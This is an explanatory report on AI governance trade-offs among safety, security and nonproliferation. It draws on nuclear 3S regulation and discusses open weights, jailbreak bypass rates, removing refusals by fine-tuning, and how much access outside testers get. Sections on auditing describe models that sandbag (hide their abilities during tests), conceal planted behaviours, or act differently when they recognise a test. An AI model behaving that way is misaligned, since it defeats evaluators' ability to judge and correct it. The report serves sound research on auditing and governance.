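# Conflicts among safety, security and nonproliferation in AI governance

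## The nuclear model and the three goals in AI

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Three of its goals concern serious harm. AI safety means preventing harm from a system's own failures or unintended behaviour, and includes the necessary research and testing. AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and other attacks. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities, or the means to build them, from spreading to actors who would misuse them. A measure that serves one of these goals can help or harm the others. For example, a company that restricts access to a model to prevent theft may also keep out researchers who would have found its faults.

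Nuclear regulators face the same kind of conflict among safety, security and safeguards, together called 3S. They use "interface" for any point where a measure for one goal helps or hinders another. In AI policy, comparable conflicts arise over whether developers should publish their models, how much access outside testers should have, and what governments should let companies export.

### Safety, security and safeguards

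The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, began work in 1957. Its statute tasked it with promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy, developing safety standards and checking that material for peaceful use did not end up in weapons. In 1972 it issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material and plants from theft and attack. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 2023), by two of the agency's advisory groups, recounts that safety and security specialists mostly worked independently of each other. The attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention to the defence of power plants and to how that defence affects safety. The first study dedicated to the subject was *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (IAEA, 2010), or INSAG-24, by the agency's International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), a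 panel of experts.

The panel defined the three terms by purpose. Safety prevents accidents and limits their consequences. Security prevents, detects and responds to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Safeguards use accounting, seals, cameras and inspections to address the diversion of nuclear material to weapons by a state. Safety engineers therefore plan for earthquakes, broken pipes and operators who misread a procedure, while security planners have to assume an opponent who studies the protective measures and looks for a way round them.

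Many features of a nuclear plant serve both safety and security. The containment structure, the thick shell around the reactor, holds radioactive material in during an accident and also shields the reactor from attack. Backup safety equipment lets a plant survive the failure of one set, so a saboteur would have to disable several.

Other features help one goal but hurt the other. Barriers that delay intruders can also delay firefighters coming in and block staff trying to get out. Heavy bunkering can make routine maintenance harder. The goals also conflict over sharing information, since safety improves when plant operators tell each other about mishaps, but security usually depends on limiting knowledge of weaknesses to a small group. A detailed safety analysis, which traces how combinations of failures lead to an accident, could show a terrorist where to strike.

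For such cases, the IAEA panel recommended that regulators ensure that security rules do not compromise safety, or the reverse. The panel accepted that some conflicts are unavoidable and advised resolving those by choosing the option with the lowest overall risk to the public. This approach is workable in a power plant because safety and security there guard against the same harm, a large release of radioactive material.

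### Four kinds of interaction

INSAG-24 did not cover safeguards. Engineers at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories have worked on all three goals together since 2015, mainly for small and advanced reactors. In *Lessons Learned from Exploring Safety, Security, and Safeguards Interfaces* (2022), Williams, Cipiti and colleagues sorted the interactions among the goals into four kinds and set a design goal for each.

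| Kind of interaction | Meaning | Design goal |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependency | Parts of the system share a risk, so trouble in one carries over to another | Find it, then reconcile the parts or decouple them |
| Conflict | Measures work against each other and raise the risk | Find it, then remove it by redesign or reconcile it by procedure |
| Gap | A connection that the system needs is missing, which raises the risk | Find it, then close it by redesign or procedure |
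| Leverage point | A measure for one goal also serves another | Find it and exploit it |

A shared power supply is a simple example of interdependency. INSAG had warned that cutting the power to an area for maintenance may also switch off its surveillance. The Sandia team gave small reactors that can afford few guards as an example of conflict. Placing the reactor and its spent fuel together gives those guards less ground to defend, but an attacker may then target less critical equipment elsewhere, such as the system that removes leftover heat after shutdown. Part of the answer is a reactor design that can stay in a safe state without cooling for long enough that outside forces can arrive, which is realistic in eight hours but not in one.

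Safety and security analyses can both miss an event that a saboteur could cause on purpose. Safety analysts leave out starting events that are extremely unlikely to happen by chance, and security analysts then use the safety model to decide which areas need protection.

The most useful example here is the pebble-bed reactor, whose fuel consists of many pebbles, each containing a tiny amount of fissionable material. For safety and efficient operation, staff must measure every pebble as it leaves the core to find out how much of its fuel is used up and whether it should go back in. For security, the loss of even one spent pebble matters, because someone could use it in a device that scatters radioactive material. Safeguards inspectors are concerned with the quantity needed for a nuclear weapon. If, hypothetically, a canister of 2,000 pebbles held that quantity, one missing pebble would be 0.05%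 of it, and inspectors could reasonably count canisters instead of pebbles.

The three groups need different levels of detail about the same fuel. Williams and colleagues class this difference as a leverage point. The instruments that operators need anyway can also supply data for tracking and accounting, if designers plan for this in the fuel-handling system. Different requirements conflict only when meeting one makes another harder to meet. The example is an engineering argument with no operating record to support it, but the distinction also applies to AI, where people often treat any difference in requirements as a forced choice.

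### The three goals in AI

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security much as nuclear regulators do. The paper uses "safety" to mean preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, and "security" to mean protecting the system from malicious outsiders, who might corrupt its training data or extract secrets from it.

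Safety and security require different ways of thinking about risk. Safety researchers can often estimate how frequently a fault will occur and work to reduce the average harm. The average is of little use against an attacker, because an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if ordinary users trigger it only once in a million attempts. The Sandia team described the same gap in another setting.

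Safety often depends on security. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which reduces accidental harm, but a determined user can look for a "jailbreak", an input that gets round the refusals. Refusals that aren't secured against such inputs can therefore fail to prevent harm. Qi and colleagues also described conflicts between the two goals. Training a model on deliberately deceptive inputs, for example, makes it harder to fool but can make it less accurate on ordinary ones.

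Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*, respectively), so negotiators may disagree about what an agreement on "AI safety" covers. The distinction mattered in nuclear cooperation, where the United States found safety technology easier to share than security technology, because sharing details of its security technology could expose its own weak points.

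Nonproliferation in AI usually concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its refusals. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders send requests only through a service it controls, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. After an open release, the developer can do neither for copies that run elsewhere. The harm a release does depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with other tools.

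Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave nonproliferation its fullest statement as a strategy for AI. They want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, and they propose three layers of defence:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers. It relies on export controls, which are legal requirements for a government licence before goods, technology or access may pass to foreign persons, and on inspections and chips that can report their location.
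- Information security protects weights and research ideas from theft and leaks.
- "AI security" is their name for measures that make a model itself hard to misuse or lose control of, such as refusals, filters and identity checks on customers.

Their labels do not match common usage. Their "information security" is the core of what most people call AI security, and much of their "AI security" belongs to safety. The word "safeguards" can also confuse readers, because in AI it usually refers to refusals and filters rather than to anything like nuclear inspections.

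Hendrycks and colleagues treat public release as the most serious form of spread because the weights are then "irreversibly proliferated". They suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They would settle for protecting weights from well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, arguing that defending them against the most capable states could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom US companies depend. To serve both research and nonproliferation, they would also give verified scientists access to dangerous capabilities that other users cannot reach.

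### Where the comparison fails

Nobody appears to have applied 3S to AI governance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four areas: the early history of the technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The joint management of safety, security and safeguards is not among them. Irma Arguello of NPSGlobal, who comes closest, separates unintended failures from deliberate misuse and calls weights the "fissile core" of AI, but she draws her nuclear lessons from nonproliferation and does not use the three-part scheme. Work on AI inside nuclear plants sometimes uses the same words but is a different subject. For example, Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, ask how AI tools will affect the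 safety, security and safeguards of nuclear energy.

The mapping is therefore mainly an analogy, and it is weakest for nonproliferation. The IAEA panel left safeguards out of INSAG-24 because they do not typically conflict with safety at power plants. Most of these plants offer little opportunity to divert material, and seals and cameras seldom get in an operator's way. Newer designs complicate this. In the IAEA's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), a forum of regulators for small reactors noted that safety concerns may close parts of a compact plant to inspectors during operation, and that adding safeguards equipment late could harm safety or security. These problems are still modest compared with the dispute over open weights, where safety research and nonproliferation can require opposite policies. Nuclear experience therefore offers much more guidance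 on conflicts between safety and security than on conflicts between safety and nonproliferation.

Safeguards, unlike most AI nonproliferation, also check what states do with material they are allowed to have. Under the bargain behind safeguards, described in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology on condition that they accept inspection. Inspectors can detect cheating in several independent ways, including the site visits, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images and material accounts listed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). AI nonproliferation so far mostly restricts supply, through limits on chip sales and guarded weights, so it is more like export controls on uranium or enrichment equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes measures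 closer to safeguards, such as cameras in data centres and inspections to find hidden computing clusters, but these remain proposals.

Nuclear accounting works because material taken from a store is missing from it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory will show no loss. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a related argument that, without an equivalent of countable material, plans for an "IAEA for AI" would reproduce the agency's form but lack the knowledge that makes it work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a reply, conceding that a trained model is intangible but noting that developing a frontier model takes enormously expensive equipment and energy. That is a good argument for monitoring chips and data centres, but such monitoring does not help once the weights have left the developer's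 control. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who compared chips with uranium, likewise found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of weights.

AI is also a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. For that reason, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model and favours practical rules for each sector. This is a stronger objection to copying nuclear institutions than to borrowing the idea of an interface because, as Hatz argues, an analogy can supply concepts and warnings even where the two technologies differ.

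AI has no common measure of harm, and this directly affects the rules borrowed from the nuclear model. INSAG could tell plant managers to choose the lowest overall risk because a radioactive release does the same harm whether an accident or an attack causes it. In AI, a decision about access may require weighing better research into a model's faults against a small chance that someone builds a pathogen, and experts disagree about the size of both.

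### Three answers to a conflict

When the goals conflict, proposals tend to take one of three approaches. The first is to restrict access, giving priority to preventing irreversible harm, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their ban on releasing expert-level virology models. The second is to keep access open unless a restriction can be justified. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that limits on access may undermine the safety used to justify them. The third is to design for all the goals from the start, as small-reactor regulators do with "3S-by-design", which brings safety, security and safeguards specialists together at the earliest stage, when conflicts are still easy to remove.

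## Open model weights: safety research against the spread of dangerous capabilities

Publishing a model's weights gives safety researchers a kind of access that no hosted service offers, and gives the same access to anyone who wants to misuse the model. The two sides of the dispute mostly agree on this, but disagree about how much safety research depends on public weights and how much harm a release adds to what people could already do.

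### The case for openness

Researchers with a model's weights can trace the signals inside it as it produces an answer, alter it to see what changes, and repeat another team's experiment on an identical copy, all without the developer's permission. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed further benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run an open model privately, adapt it to a task and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some of the institute's own research on model transparency also requires access to model weights.

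Research on tampering is one example. An attacker can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Researchers have to attempt the same attack to find out whether a defence survives it. Che and colleagues compared defences this way in 2025 and found that the best was "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

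In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would resist tampering better if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about biology that could have weapons uses. Their strictest filter removed documents that contained terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the collection. A lighter version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

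The filtered models scored low on a multiple-choice test that uses harmless knowledge as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred. The team then published the models so that others could study how removing a subject affects a model.

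Supporters of openness also want to avoid dependence on a few firms. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges that middle powers are much better off relying on foreign open models than on foreign proprietary ones, although some dependence remains. A downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer cuts off access to the hosted model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled two hosted models for all its customers in June 2026 after a US licensing order.

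Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry, likens open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The letter also claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic disputed this safety argument in a statement the same month.

### The case for restriction

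UK AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to improve the model's safeguards, withdraw the model or police its use. The developer of a closed model can repair a weakness in its safeguards, but the same weakness in a published model remains for as long as copies exist.

Refusals remain in a published model, but they offer little protection. The safeguards in recent open models barely hindered UK AISI's testers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but the government testers' results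 with other open models also suggest that such safeguards are weak.

### How much research needs public weights

A compromise would be to give weights only to researchers approved by a developer or government. Nobody seems to have counted the safety studies that needed public weights, or surveyed researchers about which projects they could have done with approved access. It is therefore uncertain how much such a policy would hinder safety research, but it would clearly hinder some types more than others.

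Researchers can often measure what a model can do without having its weights. In July 2026 UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the public release of the weights as still to come. Studies of tampering and of a model's internals do need weights. If weights were restricted, approved researchers could still do these studies, but people who failed to get approval could not, perhaps including students, small groups and a developer's critics. Replication would also be harder, since a second team would need its own approval, and nobody could publish altered copies of a restricted model as O'Brien and colleagues did with theirs.

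How much a restriction would hinder safety research also depends on which models it covers. O'Brien and colleagues worked with small models that they did not design to compete with the best of that size, so a rule limited to the most capable models would not have affected their study. Such a rule would mainly affect research on behaviour that appears only in the strongest models, where misuse is also most dangerous. The needs of research are therefore a good reason to let developers publish most models freely, but a weaker reason to publish the few most capable ones, unless approved access works badly in practice.

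### What a delay is worth in cyber security

The marginal risk of an open model that is good at hacking depends partly on how far it trails closed models. UK AISI estimated this lag by matching each open model with closed models that performed about as well and comparing release dates. On 70 short tasks, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Leading open models therefore trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

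Other measurements are similar. CAISI (2026) also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, put the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Because the methods differ, these figures don't show whether the lag is still shrinking. UK AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

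Keeping a model closed thus gives defenders roughly half a year before people can download a comparable one. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and limited access to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months of the announcement, the release of GLM-5.3 made similar abilities public.

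Finding a software flaw protects people only after they install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before they reached users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Half a year therefore helps organisations that update their software quickly much more than those that do not.

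R Street Institute's *Model Panic* questions whether limiting access to one provider's model controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. This is a fair criticism of restraint by a single company, because the delay ends when another developer publishes a model with the same capability. A rule that bound every developer could delay public access for longer, but it would need China's agreement. Some capability would still spread through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

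The capabilities held back by the delay have also become more dangerous. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that two models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, although the testers had not planted a way in. If an open model matched this ability four to seven months after the December 2026 report, it would do so between April and July 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and UK AISI warned in July 2026 that its estimate of the delay did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

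### Marginal risk in biology

Building a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as information, so tests of a model's knowledge may overstate the help it gives. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

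The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. However, the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

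AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible because answering a hard virology question takes a different skill from keeping cells alive.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the better evidence on real-world harm, but it tested models from mid-2025. By CAISI's measure, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, in overall ability, so people can probably now download models stronger than those in the trial. The trial's reassuring result may therefore no longer hold. UK AISI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models cannot show whether it does, because the estimate covers only cyber skills.

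The argument that a delay gives defenders enough time is also weaker in biology. Anthropic worries that capable models may let attackers quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defending against those viruses would take years even in the best case. A six-month delay is long enough to fix a lot of software but would do little to help prepare for a new pandemic. If models come to give novices substantial help in the laboratory, the case for never publishing such models will be much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

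### Staged release and filtered training data

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. The bypass rates that Fasano and colleagues measured suggest that the extra time did not produce strong safeguards. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had much longer than two weeks.

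Under tiered release, developers would instead decide how open to make each model based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes. Anthropic favours mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Weaker models, including most research models, would be exempt. Open releases would need stricter tests because users can remove the model's refusals and connect it to new tools, and because the release could not be reversed if a dangerous model passed by mistake. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective.

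Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data might ease the conflict itself, since a developer could give the filtered model to every researcher. Filtering would then be what the Sandia engineers call a leverage point, a measure that serves two goals at once. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

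It is also uncertain whether filtering would work as well in models far larger than those tested. Filtering probably suits biology better than cyber security, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and defend it. Anthropic mentions its research with the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as another promising method.

### Export law and published weights

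Export licensing relies on having a recipient to check, but publishing model weights makes them available to everyone at once. According to a Lawfare discussion of biological information, US export rules exclude "published" information and "fundamental research" if the material meets criteria such as being generally available to the public.

The Biden administration kept to this approach in January 2025. Its rule on advanced chips also controlled the weights of some closed models but excluded models with published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects to that exclusion. Just Security defends it, arguing that controls on open models would be porous and could disrupt innovation, and prefers that each model's mode of release depend on its risk.

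The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so the control on closed weights was not established either. Harvard Law Review considered it unlikely that officials had relied on the category for weights that the Biden-era rule was to create when they restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so the controls must apply earlier, for example to the supply of training chips. Requiring a license to publish weights would raise a constitutional problem in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections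 either way. None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. In July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using them, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic also opposed a ban, arguing that people who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. A ban would do little to prevent misuse, because the weights would stay on the internet.

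Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to build safer open models so that it does not cede the field to China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would hand leadership to other countries. Better American models could attract ordinary users and make them less dependent on Chinese developers. They would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker can still choose the capable model with the weakest safeguards.

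China's policy may matter more than any American ban. President Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) saw a three-level system emerging in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

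On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with comments open until 15 November. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. It also promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that some future releases would need a licence. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and other hosted services.

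*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026), from a Washington think tank, described the draft Chinese controls as a potential shift in China's long-standing embrace of open models. If Beijing applies the controls strictly, countries that have built on Chinese models will keep the copies they have but may not be able to download the next generation.

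## Outside scrutiny against the protection of weights

When a developer keeps a model's weights closed, outsiders can examine the model only on the developer's terms. The developer may welcome their scrutiny and still worry that it will help a thief. People use "transparency" for at least four arrangements, which expose different things:

- **Published safety documents** describe a company's tests, risk limits and security. They can reveal trade secrets or weak points, but nobody can copy a model from them.
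- **Testing through an interface** lets an outsider send requests and read the answers. The weights stay on the developer's servers, although distillation could still produce an imitation.
- **Access to a model's internals** ranges from viewing the signals inside it to holding its weights. The weights are at risk if the tester can copy them or break into the system that stores them.
- **Inspection by a rival state** could bring foreign officials into the data centres that hold the weights. Inspectors who came only to check computing capacity might also learn what security systems are installed, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns.

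### What outside testers can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At AL1, or "black-box" access, testers see a model's answers and receive little information about how the developer built it. At AL2, or "grey-box" access, they also see some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At AL3, or "white-box" access, they can examine all of the model's internals, retrain it and read comprehensive documentation.

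*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers mostly decide what level of access to offer, and that many offer only black-box access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave outside testers up to three weeks before a release and a version without refusals or filters. Two groups that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

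### What shallow tests miss

The evaluators' case comes mainly from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). A tester who sees only a model's answers can try only a small share of possible inputs, and the tester's assumptions shape which ones are tried. The tester may also misjudge why the model gave a particular answer.

Models have since become better at recognising tests, and some behave differently when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this as a reason for deeper access. Apollo sells tests for deception in models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but some experimental evidence supports it.

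*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that UK AISI staff and colleagues ran as a contest. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to hide their abilities during tests. A second team had to identify those models. It first spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and reading their internal signals, and classified one of the five correctly. It then had 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two correctly.

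Retraining did better than that score suggests. A single correct example restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its abilities. Retraining sometimes improved the ordinary models too, which made them look as if they had been hiding abilities. It was therefore better at stopping models from hiding their abilities than at identifying which ones did, but that is enough for a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which were made to hide their abilities, may have been easier to restore than a model that did so without being made to.

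*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from deep access. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour with different tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best black-box tool, which wrote many passages of plain text for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered the internals helped with some models, but none matched the best black-box tools. Many customer services do not let users bypass the chat format in this way, so developers could improve outside testing considerably by letting testers do so, without exposing any internals.

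Results like these depend on how researchers make the test models. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that readily mentioned their planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). *Pando* (2026) reports that questioning works at least as well as internal methods when a model explains itself faithfully, and that some internal methods help when its explanations are missing or misleading. AuditBench does not fit this pattern neatly, because internal tools often failed on the models trained hardest not to confess. At present, the case for deep access is better supported for retraining a model than for reading its internals.

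### How access could lead to theft

The security case starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND. It identifies 38 methods of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security company. The report also defines five security levels. SL1 withstands amateurs, SL3 withstands criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

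Nevo and colleagues advised developers to store copies of the weights on fewer systems and give fewer people access to them. Giving outside testers direct access conflicts with that advice, since a thief could bribe, hack or impersonate any of them. Nevo and colleagues also recommended that developers hire outside specialists to attack their defences, so good security requires some outside scrutiny.

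Developers do not publicly state which level they meet. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Work on the highest level is at an early stage, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reached only its first revision in 2026. If weights are on employees' laptops, a tester who can only send requests adds little risk by comparison. As developers close the easier routes to the weights, testers with deep access will account for more of the remaining risk.

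The know-how behind a model is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal it. A person could pass on some of this know-how in a brief conversation, and Charnock and colleagues note that testers who work for several developers could accidentally carry it from one developer to another.

### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to match kinds of access with security risks. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations with other specialists. The 39 experts consulted included staff of AI developers, evaluators and security researchers.

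The experts settled on seven categories of risk, with "weaponisation", or real-world harm, as a possible outcome. Hurel and colleagues then rated each risk for different types of access. They count six types in their summary, but their matrix has eight rows. A "high" rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

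The table covers one shallow type of access, sending queries to a model, and one deep type, reading the model's internals. It lists only some of the controls the taskforce proposed for each risk.

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Secure hardware, no exports, session logs |
| Rebuilding it from knowledge of its design | Low | Medium | Need-to-know access, review of query patterns |
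| Altering the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | None listed |
| Getting round its refusals | High | Medium | Time limits, rules on disclosing weaknesses |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | Vetting, access tiers |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Secure handling, staff training |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Hardware keys, minimal privileges |
| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | Not applicable | Automatic expiry, closing checklists |

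Shallow access therefore carries some risk. Queries rate as a higher risk than reading internals for bypassing refusals, and they can help someone steal a model by imitating it. Reading internals rates as a high risk for theft, but the category covers both viewing a model's signals and reading its weights. This single rating hides the fact that a tester who views signals through a supervised tool poses much less danger than one who can download the weights.

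Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access. They rate the risk of someone altering the model as high, but the risk of theft as only medium. This type of access helped most in UK AISI's contest, yet the taskforce lists no controls specifically against altering a model, though it proposes isolated retraining as a control on jailbreaks. A developer could let testers retrain a separate copy and delete it afterwards, so that their changes never reached customers.

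The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They estimate how much a type of access would help an attacker, but not how often attacks would happen. Many of the supporting incidents did not involve outside testers, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has a commercial interest in how much access testers receive, supported the project. The study does not cover open models or access by government regulators.

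### Deep access without a copy of the weights

The two sides disagree over whether deep access can find faults that shallow access misses without materially raising the risk of theft. The answer depends largely on whether testers receive the weights themselves. In 2023 Meta vetted researchers before sending them its LLaMA model, but the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Under "structured access", the weights stay with the developer. Testers submit experiments through an interface that runs them and returns only permitted results. The developer can log each session, prevent downloads and issue accounts that expire. For more sensitive work, testers can visit a secure site where staff escort them and control what they take away. Hardware enclaves, which isolate a computation from the rest of a machine, could let a tester study a model without seeing its weights. Cryptographic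 proofs could let a developer demonstrate a fact about a model without revealing the underlying data.

These methods have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues say that the privacy tools need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Returned results can also leak information. For example, researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's design from its word probabilities.

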